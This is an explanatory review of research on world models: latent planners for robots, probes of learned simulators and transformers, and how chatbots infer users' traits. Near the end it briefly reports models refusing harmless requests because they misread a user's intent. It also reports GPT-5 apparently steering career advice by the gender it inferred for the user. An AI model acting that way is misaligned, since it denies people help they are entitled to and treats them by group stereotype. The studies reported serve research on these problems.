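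A system that predicts latent states instead of pixels can reach zero error without learning anything. If the encoder gives every image the same numbers, the next latent state is perfectly predictable. To prevent this, designers either add a penalty that keeps the encodings spread out or train the encoder first and then leave it fixed.

Meta trained the encoder of V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent content of hidden regions. The survey *World Models* reports that Meta then needed less than 62 hours of robot video to add a transition model that responds to actions. The resulting system could plan movements for real robot arms without being trained on the specific task.

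RoboJEPA builds on a later version of that encoder. Zholus and colleagues trained transition models of up to 8 billion weights on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. For half of the training objective, the model receives only the first few encoded images and all of the actions. It has to predict the remaining latent states from its own earlier predictions, which teaches it to cope with its own errors.

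The length of these training rollouts seems to matter. When Zholus and colleagues trained with two-step rollouts, a model with 300 million weights was better than a model with one billion at moving a simulated arm around an obstacle. When they used ten steps, success rose steadily with the amount of computing used in training. But they also added higher-resolution images, so longer rollouts may not explain the whole difference.

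Different abilities appeared at different amounts of training compute. Simulated arms could reach a position in space with models trained using about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, but getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². Pushing an object towards a target didn't work at all below about 10²². In that task the arm starts and finishes in the same position, so a model that predicts only the arm's own movement doesn't help.

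On a real robot arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. Its prediction error was close to the level where the fitted curve flattens out, so more computing power would probably not help much with the same data and training method.

Another way to limit the build-up of errors is to predict in fewer, longer steps. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacked several JEPAs, each predicting twice as far ahead per step as the one below. The top level plans a rough route, and each level's predictions become goals for the level below, down to the lowest, which chooses the movements. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, the success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three.

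The improvement came from dividing the route and from giving each level its own latent space. A control version that divided the route in the same way, but used one latent space for every level, succeeded little more than half as often as the full system. When the researchers kept a single planner and only changed it to measure distance to the goal in the top level's latent space, it succeeded 22% of the time. The top level's space helps because it largely leaves out the position of the robot's legs. In the lowest level's space, a robot standing in the right place with its legs in a different position may look far from its goal.

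Adding levels didn't always help. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. In a block-pushing task, using three levels worked badly, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples.

### What the simulators represent

Robot engineers can program a conventional simulator to report where every object is, but learned simulators rarely offer this. Wang and colleagues examined 163 papers on such systems and found only six whose systems let a user query the state of objects or physical quantities while the simulator was running. Researchers who want to find out what the others represent need the same probes they use on language models.

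*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two simulators that had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong from their screens. IRIS divides each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens and predicts them with a transformer. DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise from a random image. Zhang took the true positions of objects from the game's memory. The table shows the best linear probe scores (R²) for Breakout, next to the scores of a probe trained on the raw pixels.

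| What the probe predicted | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score don't count as evidence, since the pixels alone give equally good results. But the ball's position is much easier to read from either network than from the pixels, although both networks represent its height poorly. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, the probes for the ball reached 0.97 and 0.98.

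But the baseline for the ball is too low. Its negative R² is worse than always guessing the average, probably because a linear probe copes badly with thousands of pixels. The ball is visible on the screen, so a short program could locate it by looking for a small moving patch. In IRIS, the image encoder alone scored 0.83, and the transformer, which does the predicting, raised this only to 0.85. The probes therefore show mainly that these systems encode the ball's position. Testing whether they represent its motion would require probing for speed and direction, as Brodjian and colleagues did in their world of drifting discs.

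Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of about 0.97, and Zhang takes this as confirmation that IRIS uses the representations. This is much weaker evidence than the Othello-GPT result, because Zhang measured only the size of the change and not whether, for example, shifting the ball's position to the left made the ball appear further left in the next frame. Shifting the paddle's position had about 16 times as much effect as shifting the ball's, so IRIS may make little use of the information about the ball that the probe finds.

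Probes of H-JEPA reveal more about what a simulator discards. In the maze, the robot's location was easy to read at every level, but the position of its legs became harder to read at higher levels. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses a corridor, so they are hard to predict over long steps. Similarly, a coloured dot that occasionally jumped to a random place disappeared from the higher levels of another model. The effect was small in tasks with robot arms, where the fast and slow parts of the scene move at more similar speeds.

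### Do video models get the physics right?

A realistic video is weak evidence of accurate physics. TechRadar gives the example of a ball rolling down a hill, which a model can show convincingly without having learned the physical laws involved. Physics-IQ, a benchmark published in January 2025, measures physical accuracy separately from realism. It uses recordings of 66 simple physical events, each filmed twice. It gives video models the opening of each recording and compares the continuation they generate with what really happened. A score of 100% means the generated video was as close to the real one as a second real take.

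The best model scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora, whose videos were hardest to distinguish from real ones, scored only 10%. By April 2025 a newer model, MAGI-1, had scored 56%. All of these models are much older than Genie 4, so their scores are poor evidence about current systems, but they show that a realistic-looking video can still get the physics wrong.

A system that predicts in latent space doesn't necessarily learn accurate physics either. IntPhys 2, which Meta released in June 2025, uses pairs of videos that are the same until something impossible happens in one of them. A system with sound expectations should make a larger prediction error on the impossible video. People got nearly every pair right, while V-JEPA 2 did little better than chance in many test conditions. V-JEPA 2 could name the action in a short clip 77% of the time, so it had learned to recognize what people do with objects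 without reliably learning which events are physically impossible.

Wang and colleagues think the training objective is at fault because it teaches video generators which images tend to follow which, not the laws that hold everywhere. This is plausible, but the same argument would have wrongly predicted that Othello-GPT could not learn the board. Research priorities may also contribute. Of the 200 papers in their survey, 62.5% had control over the generated scene as a main contribution, and only 17% had physics.

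### Does a world model need a different design from an LLM?

LeCun argues that it does. He accepts that LLMs are useful, especially for writing code, but says they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all" (The News International, *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*), because they learn the structure of language without contact with the physical world and have no lasting memory of their own experience. He left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to develop world models based on JEPA (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026.

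Dubois replies that LeCun confuses what a system outputs with what it represents. Othello-GPT outputs only the names of squares, yet its activations represent the state of the board. Zhu adds that text contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A model has to predict the result of an action to continue "She dropped the glass and it", and has to infer the action from its result to continue "The glass was in pieces because she". Training on text can therefore teach a model something about both. Developers have already trained LLMs to simulate environments described in text.

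Dubois also offers a formal argument that every LLM is a world model. The state is the text so far, the only action is to add a token, and the next state is the text with that token added. This is true but proves little, because the transition rule only describes how text is extended and contains nothing about glasses or streets. Whether an LLM has a model of those depends on how it chooses the next token, which the definition doesn't specify.

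The practical case for a separate design is stronger than the claim that text prediction can't produce a world model. Text rarely records how hard to grip a cup or exactly how far it slides when pushed, and a robot needs that information many times a minute. Dubois accepts that current LLMs do not plan with a latent simulator that responds to actions, but points out that the data for building one are scarce, at around 10⁹ recorded steps with known actions, compared with 10¹³ tokens of text. V-JEPA 2 has narrowed this gap by learning mostly from ordinary video.

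Robot tests haven't yet shown whether simulating outcomes works better than choosing movements directly. Zholus and colleagues compared RoboJEPA with π0.5, a system that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements without simulating the outcome. π0.5 was better at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, succeeding 53% of the time to RoboJEPA's 27%, but it never managed to just lift one, which RoboJEPA did half the time. The comparison is uneven because RoboJEPA received a picture of the goal, while π0.5 received only a written instruction. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because its robot training data rarely contained the word "lift".

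## Can a model predict well with a wrong picture of the world, and does richer data correct it?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that gave good directions around Manhattan until it met detours. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and computed routes between them. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of turns such as north, east and south-west, then trained transformers to predict the next turn. The transformers never received a map of the city, which the researchers represented as 4,580 junctions and 9,846 stretches of street.

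The routes came in three sets: the shortest route for each ride, near-shortest routes that the researchers found by randomly altering street lengths, and random walks around the city. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, whichever set they were trained on. The network trained on shortest routes also found the shortest way between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

To see what street map such directions implied, Vafa and colleagues collected trips from the random-walk network between 6,400 pairs of points. A program drew a map from these trips, keeping every junction in its real place and adding a false street only when a trip could not be drawn with real ones. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others on bridges. Occasional random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers mislabelled turns in correct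 trips at the network's own error rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real one.

They also proved that a network whose next-turn predictions were all exactly right would have recovered the whole map. Nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less. For example, in a game where players drop discs into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a move is legal if the chosen column isn't full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

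### Two tests on a street with four junctions

Suppose four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie in a row from west to east. A van can go either way from B or C, but only east from A and only west from D.

Starting from A, the lists "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B. If a network accepts "east, east" after one list but not the other, it has failed to treat them as leading to the same place. Vafa and colleagues call this test sequence compression. In the Manhattan test, the two trips also had the same destination, and a network "accepted" a continuation if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

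Their other test, sequence distinction, checks whether a network tells different places apart. B and C allow the same next turns, so distinguishing them takes a sequence of at least two turns, such as "east, east", which is possible from B but runs off the end of the road from C. Recall is the share of these distinguishing sequences that the network gets right. Precision is the share of the differences implied by the network's predictions that are real.

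In the table, 1 is a perfect score on both tests. A detour replaces the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the percentages are the chance of a detour at each turn.

| | Shortest routes | Near-shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights in the network | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
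| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid trips, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid trips, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid trips, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes averaged about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of trips would include one. About that share of trips failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a trip fail. The random-walk network was far more robust to detours, although it failed the compression test half the time.

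LLMs showed a similar gap on seating puzzles. GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken, solved every three-person puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could follow. It scored 0.21 on compression, which measures this consistency.

### A wrong map, or a lost driver?

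A driver with a perfect map of the streets will also make illegal turns if they lose track of where the car is. So an impossible map drawn from a network's outputs doesn't prove that the network contains an impossible map.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, averaged the random-walk network's activations at each junction over many trips, then located the taxi on new trips by finding the closest average. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of junctions. They also trained probes to predict which junction a given turn would lead to, and the probes were right for 89% of legal turns from junctions left out of their training. The network therefore had information about both where the taxi was and how the streets connect.

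The network also used this information to choose turns. The researchers picked pairs of junctions that were next to the same destination but required different turns to reach it. With the taxi at one junction, they edited the network's activations to represent it at the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position. When they inserted a random junction instead, it did so in 8%.

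The illegal turns came mostly from the network losing track of the taxi's position. The network represents more than 4,500 junctions in about 244 dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true junction is weak, another junction can become more active, and the network may pick a turn that is legal only there. The signal was especially weak when a trip had lasted at least 60 turns and the destination was still at least 20 away. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test trips, but they account for 57% of the illegal turns.

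In 146 pairs of trips that ended at the same junction, the network internally represented the correct location for both trips every time, even in the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. The errors arose later, in the long continuations. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. The compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so either this repair is imperfect or something else is also wrong.

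The same method worked less well on the networks trained on efficient routes, reliably locating only 13% of junctions in the shortest-route network and 17% in the near-shortest one. Vafa and colleagues' probe had read the current junction from the shortest-route network 91% of the time, so the position may be present in a form that the averaging method misses. Even so, it was of little use after a detour. In both networks, part of the activations tracked the direction of the destination, and editing that part changed the route. This directional information and some local patterns seem to be enough for finding short routes, as long as nothing unusual happens.

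### Orbits without gravity

Planets offer a similar test with a famous answer. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the Sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position very well, but Newton's law also applies to a falling apple.

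Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for unseen systems had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it briefly on new tasks to see how it would generalize from a few examples, a test they call an inductive bias probe.

To use the probe on the street with four junctions, an engineer would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on a few labelled lists of turns. If the network relies on places, it should then give every list that ends at B the same label. For the orbits, the researchers trained 100 copies of the network, each on a different simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for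 orbits in very similar states.

They also trained the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. For a larger set of simulated systems, they had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's force predictions. It found a different formula in each of five samples, and three of the formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), didn't involve distance. When the program instead had to match the predictions of a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

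Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. The bad predictions are better evidence than the formulas, because a formula search can return almost anything when it is fitted to poor numbers. The probe may also miss useful knowledge. By its measure, a transformer trained on Othello moves was no better than an untrained one at giving the same answer for the same board. But after further training, the Othello model could tell which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the model that started untrained.

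Three LLMs, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did poorly. The researchers gave them complete orbits and ten force values per orbit, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. All three models can state Newton's law, so they failed because they didn't recognize that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are more than a year old.

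*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the transformer's failure to the way it received positions. The original study cut each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network had to learn that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this imperfectly, and a linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

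They then trained transformers on simpler orbits, giving coordinates as ordinary numbers and adding some noise to make the networks robust to their own errors. With 100 positions in the context, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The networks with long contexts made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many positions is less affected by noise in any one of them.

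A transformer can learn something like Newton's force, but in these experiments it did so only when its designers withheld the long history that Kepler's method needs. The evidence comes only from probes. Every orbit had the same central mass, so the experiments could not test whether a network would learn how the force depends on mass.

### What richer data changes

The taxi results suggest that varied routes help a great deal, but the three networks also differed in size and in the amount of training data. The network trained on near-shortest routes had about 17 times as many weights as the shortest-route network and 14 times as much data, but it did no better on compression or detours. The random-walk network was the same size as the near-shortest network and had less than three times as much data, yet it did far better. Beckmann and colleagues also found that a much smaller network trained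 on random walks had an equally good map. Variety is therefore the most likely cause of the improvement.

The same pattern appears in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed both coherence tests and one trained on championship games failed them. But data from people isn't always too narrow, since Karvonen's chess network learned the board from 16 million human games.

The amount of data needed also depends on how finely it divides the world. Using a simple wave in place of orbits, Liu and colleagues measured how the error in a network's internal map of positions changes with the number of training tokens, D, and the number of bins, V:

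1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the error by slightly more than half, while doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2.5. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped much less as the dataset approached 100 million tokens. Using 128 bins made the map much better.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLMs to simulate more complicated worlds. They recorded AI agents working in five text environments and trained the LLMs to predict each environment's reply to an action. Three of the environments (a household, a science laboratory and a text adventure) follow fixed rules, while the other two (an online shop and a collection of software tools) are much more open-ended.

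A trained model with 7 billion weights predicted the exact reply more than 98% of the time in the household and the laboratory. Accuracy stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded episodes in the rule-based environments and at about 70,000 in the shop, but was still improving at 160,000 with the tools. A model with 1.5 billion weights captured most of the rule-based environments, while larger models did better in the open-ended ones.

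The researchers also let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the rule-based environments, the replayed actions succeeded 91–96% as often as agents working directly in them. In the shop the figure was 67%, largely because the simulator had to invent the search results. Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's figure from 56% to nearly 100%. More training episodes could not have supplied that information, because a simulator can't deduce what a shop has in stock.

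Varied behaviour mattered too, though less clearly than in the taxi study. For the laboratory, Li and colleagues compared a simulator trained on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. For new agents that had contributed to neither set, the mixed data raised the replayed success rate from an average of 83% of the real rate to 91%. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the new agents, had the largest gain, from 49% to 81%, but its replayed success rate rose only from about 6% of tasks to 10%. For the four agents in the mixed set, the average fell from 81% of the real rate to 79%.

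### Why more data may not help

Extra data can repeat the same situations. Efficient routes rarely include a wrong turn, so a billion more of them would teach a network little about recovering from one. Even random walks have this problem to some extent. Beckmann and colleagues' network failed mostly on long trips when it was still far from the destination, and its training data included almost no such cases. The researchers suggest adding them, which would probably help more than another billion ordinary trips.

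Varied data can still fit more than one explanation. In the simulated solar systems, the planets didn't affect one another, so each followed an ellipse, and fitting the ellipse predicted its path as well as calculating the force did. More orbits of this kind would not favour Newton's law of force over Kepler's ellipses. They also would not reveal a planet's own mass, which affects the force but has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this in their formula search by giving the network two force values from each test orbit. Data from a case in which the explanations disagree would help, such as a passing star that pulls a planet off its ellipse.

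A detail can also be present in the data and make little difference to the training score. Two Othello boards may differ in several discs and still allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to write out the board, many of the incorrect boards they produced still had exactly the right set of legal moves. The taxi network also groups junctions by their legal turns, and it learned these groups before it could reliably tell the junctions within them apart. It eventually learned to do so, so such grouping may be only a stage in learning.

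If a detail doesn't affect the training score, changing the training task may work better than adding data. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several turns ahead at once, which should make the activations more similar for different histories that lead to the same future. On the shortest taxi routes, predicting four turns ahead raised the compression score only from 0.108 to 0.119, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.298.

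Adding a training term that ties each prediction to the network's own later activations produced larger gains. With this term and eight turns, compression reached 0.143, and the share of valid trips with 1% detours rose from 69% to 73%, but distinction precision fell further, to 0.285. These gains are small compared with the difference random walks made.

Training models to predict further ahead also encouraged impossible shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues showed this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a simple model to predict two steps ahead strengthened a step from A to D, which is in neither route. In transformers trained on random road networks, predicting four steps ahead made such shortcuts about four times as likely, though still only about one in 10,000.

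### Do larger models converge on the same picture?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) takes a more optimistic view, proposing that large neural networks trained on different data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Part of the evidence is that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar.

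One way to measure this agreement uses photographs with captions. A vision model processes the photographs and an LLM processes the captions. For each captioned photograph, researchers list the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model, then do the same for the LLM. If the two lists for a photograph of a dog on a beach have three entries in common, its score is 0.3.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. It also reports that different similarity measures give inconsistent results. Gröger and colleagues (2026) dispute the evidence in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. According to a summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), they object that the room for chance correlations grows, so some of the apparent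 convergence may be spurious.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Trained models scored 0.612 and untrained ones 0.864, where 1 means most similar. Networks of similar design evidently resemble one another before training, so a high score alone is little evidence of shared understanding. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and it was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. These results are a serious problem for the claim that language models converge on a shared understanding, but less of a problem for the agreement between vision and language models, which can't come from having read the same text.

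Even if models agreed, their shared picture of the world could be wrong. Two networks trained on the same shortest taxi routes could have very similar activations and both fail when a detour is needed. Most of the evidence for convergence also concerns static images and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether models also converge on how actions change the world.

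## What do chatbots represent about the person they are talking to?

The best answer to a question often depends on who is asking. Advice on what to wear to a wedding should differ between a man and a woman, and advice on a programming error should differ between a beginner and an expert. Inferring a writer's traits can help an LLM trained on human writing predict the text, just as estimating players' skill could help the chess network predict their moves.

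The model has to work out a new user's traits from the context, as it does with the van's position. Its weights contribute only general knowledge, such as which names, jobs and hobbies tend to go with which kinds of people.

### Reading a user's age, gender and income

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2-Chat. Few conversations with real people are labelled with the user's age, gender, education and economic status, so they had LLMs play the users. After each conversation they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at that point. The probes chose the right category in 94–98% of cases.

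Garg found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases does about as well as the probes. It was right 92–98% of the time, and all of these probe scores were within its margin of error. It did equally well with only the user's messages, so its accuracy didn't depend on the chatbot's replies. An LLM told to play a schoolchild will probably mention homework, and a word counter can classify the user from little more than such words. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 76–90%, so some of its success came from the habits of the particular LLM that wrote the text.

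The word counter scores as high as 98%, so even a probe reading a perfect representation could hardly do better. Garg concludes that the probe scores don't show whether the model represents its users' attributes.

### Changing the user without changing the text

Chen and colleagues also tried to steer the model by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it was answering, so that it would treat the user as, for example, richer or poorer. They tested this on 30 questions for each attribute, and it worked 93–100% of the time with probes trained for steering. In one example, the model's answer about flights to Hawaii changed with the economic status the researchers had set.

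The word counts show that the text reveals the attribute, which weakens the case based on a probe's accuracy. They don't affect the steering result, because the text stays the same in that test, so any systematic difference between the answers must come from the edited activations.

Steering has a different limitation, because it shows only that a direction can affect the answer. The model might make little use of that direction in ordinary conversations. Or, as in the rhyme experiment, the edit might have a cruder effect, and the direction for "rich user" might just make the model more likely to mention expensive things.

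*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by the same group, addressed part of this in several open models. The researchers measured how cues in a conversation changed the probe's reading, and then how changing the internal representation affected the answer. Over 120 requests, editing the representation had the same effect as putting the information about the user into the text, as one would expect if a stated fact about the user affects the answer through this representation. Models also suggested gradually more expensive items as the researchers raised the user's represented economic status.

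Without further training, probes fitted on role-played conversations also identified the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters 89.5% of the time. This is a harder test because people wrote the comments, so the probes can't succeed by detecting the habits of a role-playing LLM. But people often mention their gender in passing, and the result has no baseline showing how well simple word counts would predict it.

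### What the model assumes and what is true

A chatbot's model of its user can be wrong and still shape its answers. If a chatbot mistakes a man for a woman and recommends a dress, a probe that outputs "female" has read the chatbot's user model correctly, even though the user is male. Scoring probes against users' actual attributes therefore doesn't separate the chatbot's errors about the user from the probe's errors in reading the chatbot.

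At the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, separated the two by measuring *revealed beliefs*. They asked the model a follow-up question whose answer depends on the attribute without naming it. For instance, if the model is asked where to renew a driving licence and names an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan. Another LLM then judged which value of the attribute each answer assumed. It answered as a multiple-choice question, several times over with the options in a different order. The revealed belief in a value a is the average probability the judge gave it,

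p(a) = (1/Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ(a)

where i runs over N answers from the model and j over m orderings of the options. If one answer points to Japan with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the revealed belief in Japan is 0.7. Models also have defaults. Llama tends to assume that a user is American, so an answer suited to an American is weak evidence that it inferred anything. Choi and colleagues therefore kept an example only if the belief was stronger than it was without any information about the user.

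The examples covered 80 attributes, from age group to how often someone exercises. Each had an instruction that revealed the user's attribute and a question from the user that depended on it. A filter kept only the examples where the model's answers clearly revealed the intended value. Only about a fifth passed for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and about a quarter for one with 70 billion. So even when an LLM is given a fact about a user, its answers often don't clearly reflect that fact where it should matter.

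Choi and colleagues used the remaining examples to train decoders, which are LLMs that answer questions about another model's activations. The decoders received only the activations at the user's question, so they could not copy the answer from the instruction.

The most informative test used real conversations from PRISM, a dataset whose participants had filled in a survey about themselves. To find out what gender the smaller Llama model assumed, Choi and colleagues asked it to write a made-up obituary of the user and the summary box of a Wikipedia biography. They kept the conversations in which both implied the same gender. The decoder matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked Llama directly. The decoder matched the gender Llama had assumed 73% of the time, better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders.

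The 61% is only modestly better than guessing, which would be right about half the time if men and women are about equally common. It is also far below the 94–98% from role-played conversations, which suggests that ordinary users reveal much less about themselves than invented ones do. The 73% is better evidence of a user model, because the decoder sometimes correctly identified the chatbot's assumption about a user even when that assumption was wrong.

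Revealed beliefs are hard to measure, though. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the main character a woman, so the apparent belief came from the request itself. Choi and colleagues found no requests that were neutral enough for the larger model, or for attributes other than gender, so they had to use the survey answers in those cases.

Asking directly worked much worse with the larger model. It gave the true gender 26% of the time in open-ended questions and 6% of the time in multiple choice. Guessing randomly between male and female would be right about 50% of the time, so the model probably declined or chose some other option in most cases. The decoder scored 47%, which is much higher than 6% but no better than random guessing.

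Choi and colleagues then tested whether editing Llama's activations would change its answers. For example, they took the activations for a user who seemed to be Swiss, adjusted them in 20 small steps until the decoder's prediction changed to Lebanese, and put the result back into Llama. Llama's answers usually changed as well when the decoder read every layer. When the decoder read only a middle layer, its prediction still changed easily, but Llama's behaviour changed much less. The middle-layer decoder had identified users' attributes just as well, so the edits had mostly changed its prediction without changing the information about the user that Llama relied on.

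Without relying on the decoder, the researchers also traced which neurons most influenced Llama's assumption about a user's country. They found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Increasing the activity of the France neurons made Llama more likely to write that the user came from France. It also raised both decoders' readings, although neither had been trained on edits of this kind. This is good evidence that the decoders pick up something Llama uses, at least for countries.

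### Names, jobs and hobbies

The evidence is stronger still when the test cues share no words with the examples used to train the probe. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes on messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Many messages also described someone else, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probe had to separate the user from other people. They then tested the same probes on messages that gave only a name or an occupation. Counting words in messages like "I'm a woman" gives no information about the name "Emily", so success on this test must come largely from the model's knowledge of names.

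In Magistral, a French model, the probe correctly ranked pairs of one typically male and one typically female first name 98.9% of the time. It did nearly as well at telling surnames most common among Black Americans from those most common among white Americans. For occupations, the probe's gender scores closely followed the share of women in each job in US statistics, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. The class scores followed wages less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70.

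These associations probably come from the training text. One of the four models, OLMo, has public training data. In that data, the share of women among people described as doing a job correlated at 0.80 with the gender OLMo inferred from that job. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that such correlations don't prove where the associations came from.

A user model built this way consists largely of group averages, so it describes a type of person rather than the individual user. If nine in ten people in a profession are women, the assumption that a user in that profession is a woman will be correct nine times in ten, but wrong for every man who does the job.

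Such assumptions can even compete with what users say about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 conversations built from templates to control exactly what the user revealed. In some, the user gave no personal information but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically associated with one group. With Gemma 2, a Google model, the probe classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations after neutral topics and 98.8% after stereotypically Asian ones. With Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

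In other conversations, the user stated an identity at the start and then discussed topics associated with a different group. Stating the identity usually weakened the effect of the stereotypes but did not remove it. In Llama, the probe still assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

Some of this may be noise from the probes, which were trained on short introductions. In long neutral conversations with Gemma, their readings became increasingly random for some attributes. But the effect also appeared in some of the models' answers. When a user who had talked about stereotypically Asian things asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when asked directly about the user's race or gender, so asking directly would not have revealed the assumption.

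Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar contrast in GPT-5. It declined more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. Yet when given a pair of occupations, it recommended the stereotypically male one 83% of the time if its stored notes about the user mentioned a sport associated with men, compared with 63% for a sport associated with women. They interpret this as the model inferring the user's gender and acting on it. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5's activations. A taste for boxing might also affect job advice without any inference about gender. Their steering experiments on open models don't show which explanation is right, because they changed guesses about users' first names and parents' countries, not career advice.

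*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* (2026) studies four kinds of user trait besides demographics: what users know, intend, feel and believe. Each kind has several subtypes, and the activations encode each kind in a small set of related directions, called a subspace, instead of along one general "user" direction. A prompt's position in these subspaces helped predict whether the model would refuse it. This makes sense, since a question about a dangerous chemical means something different from a worried parent than from someone planning an attack. A model that misjudges intent could therefore refuse a harmless request or answer a harmful one.

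### Does the model track what a person believes?

Psychologists use the term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In a classic test, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. To predict where Sally will look for the ball, the person taking the test has to distinguish where Sally believes it is from where it actually is.

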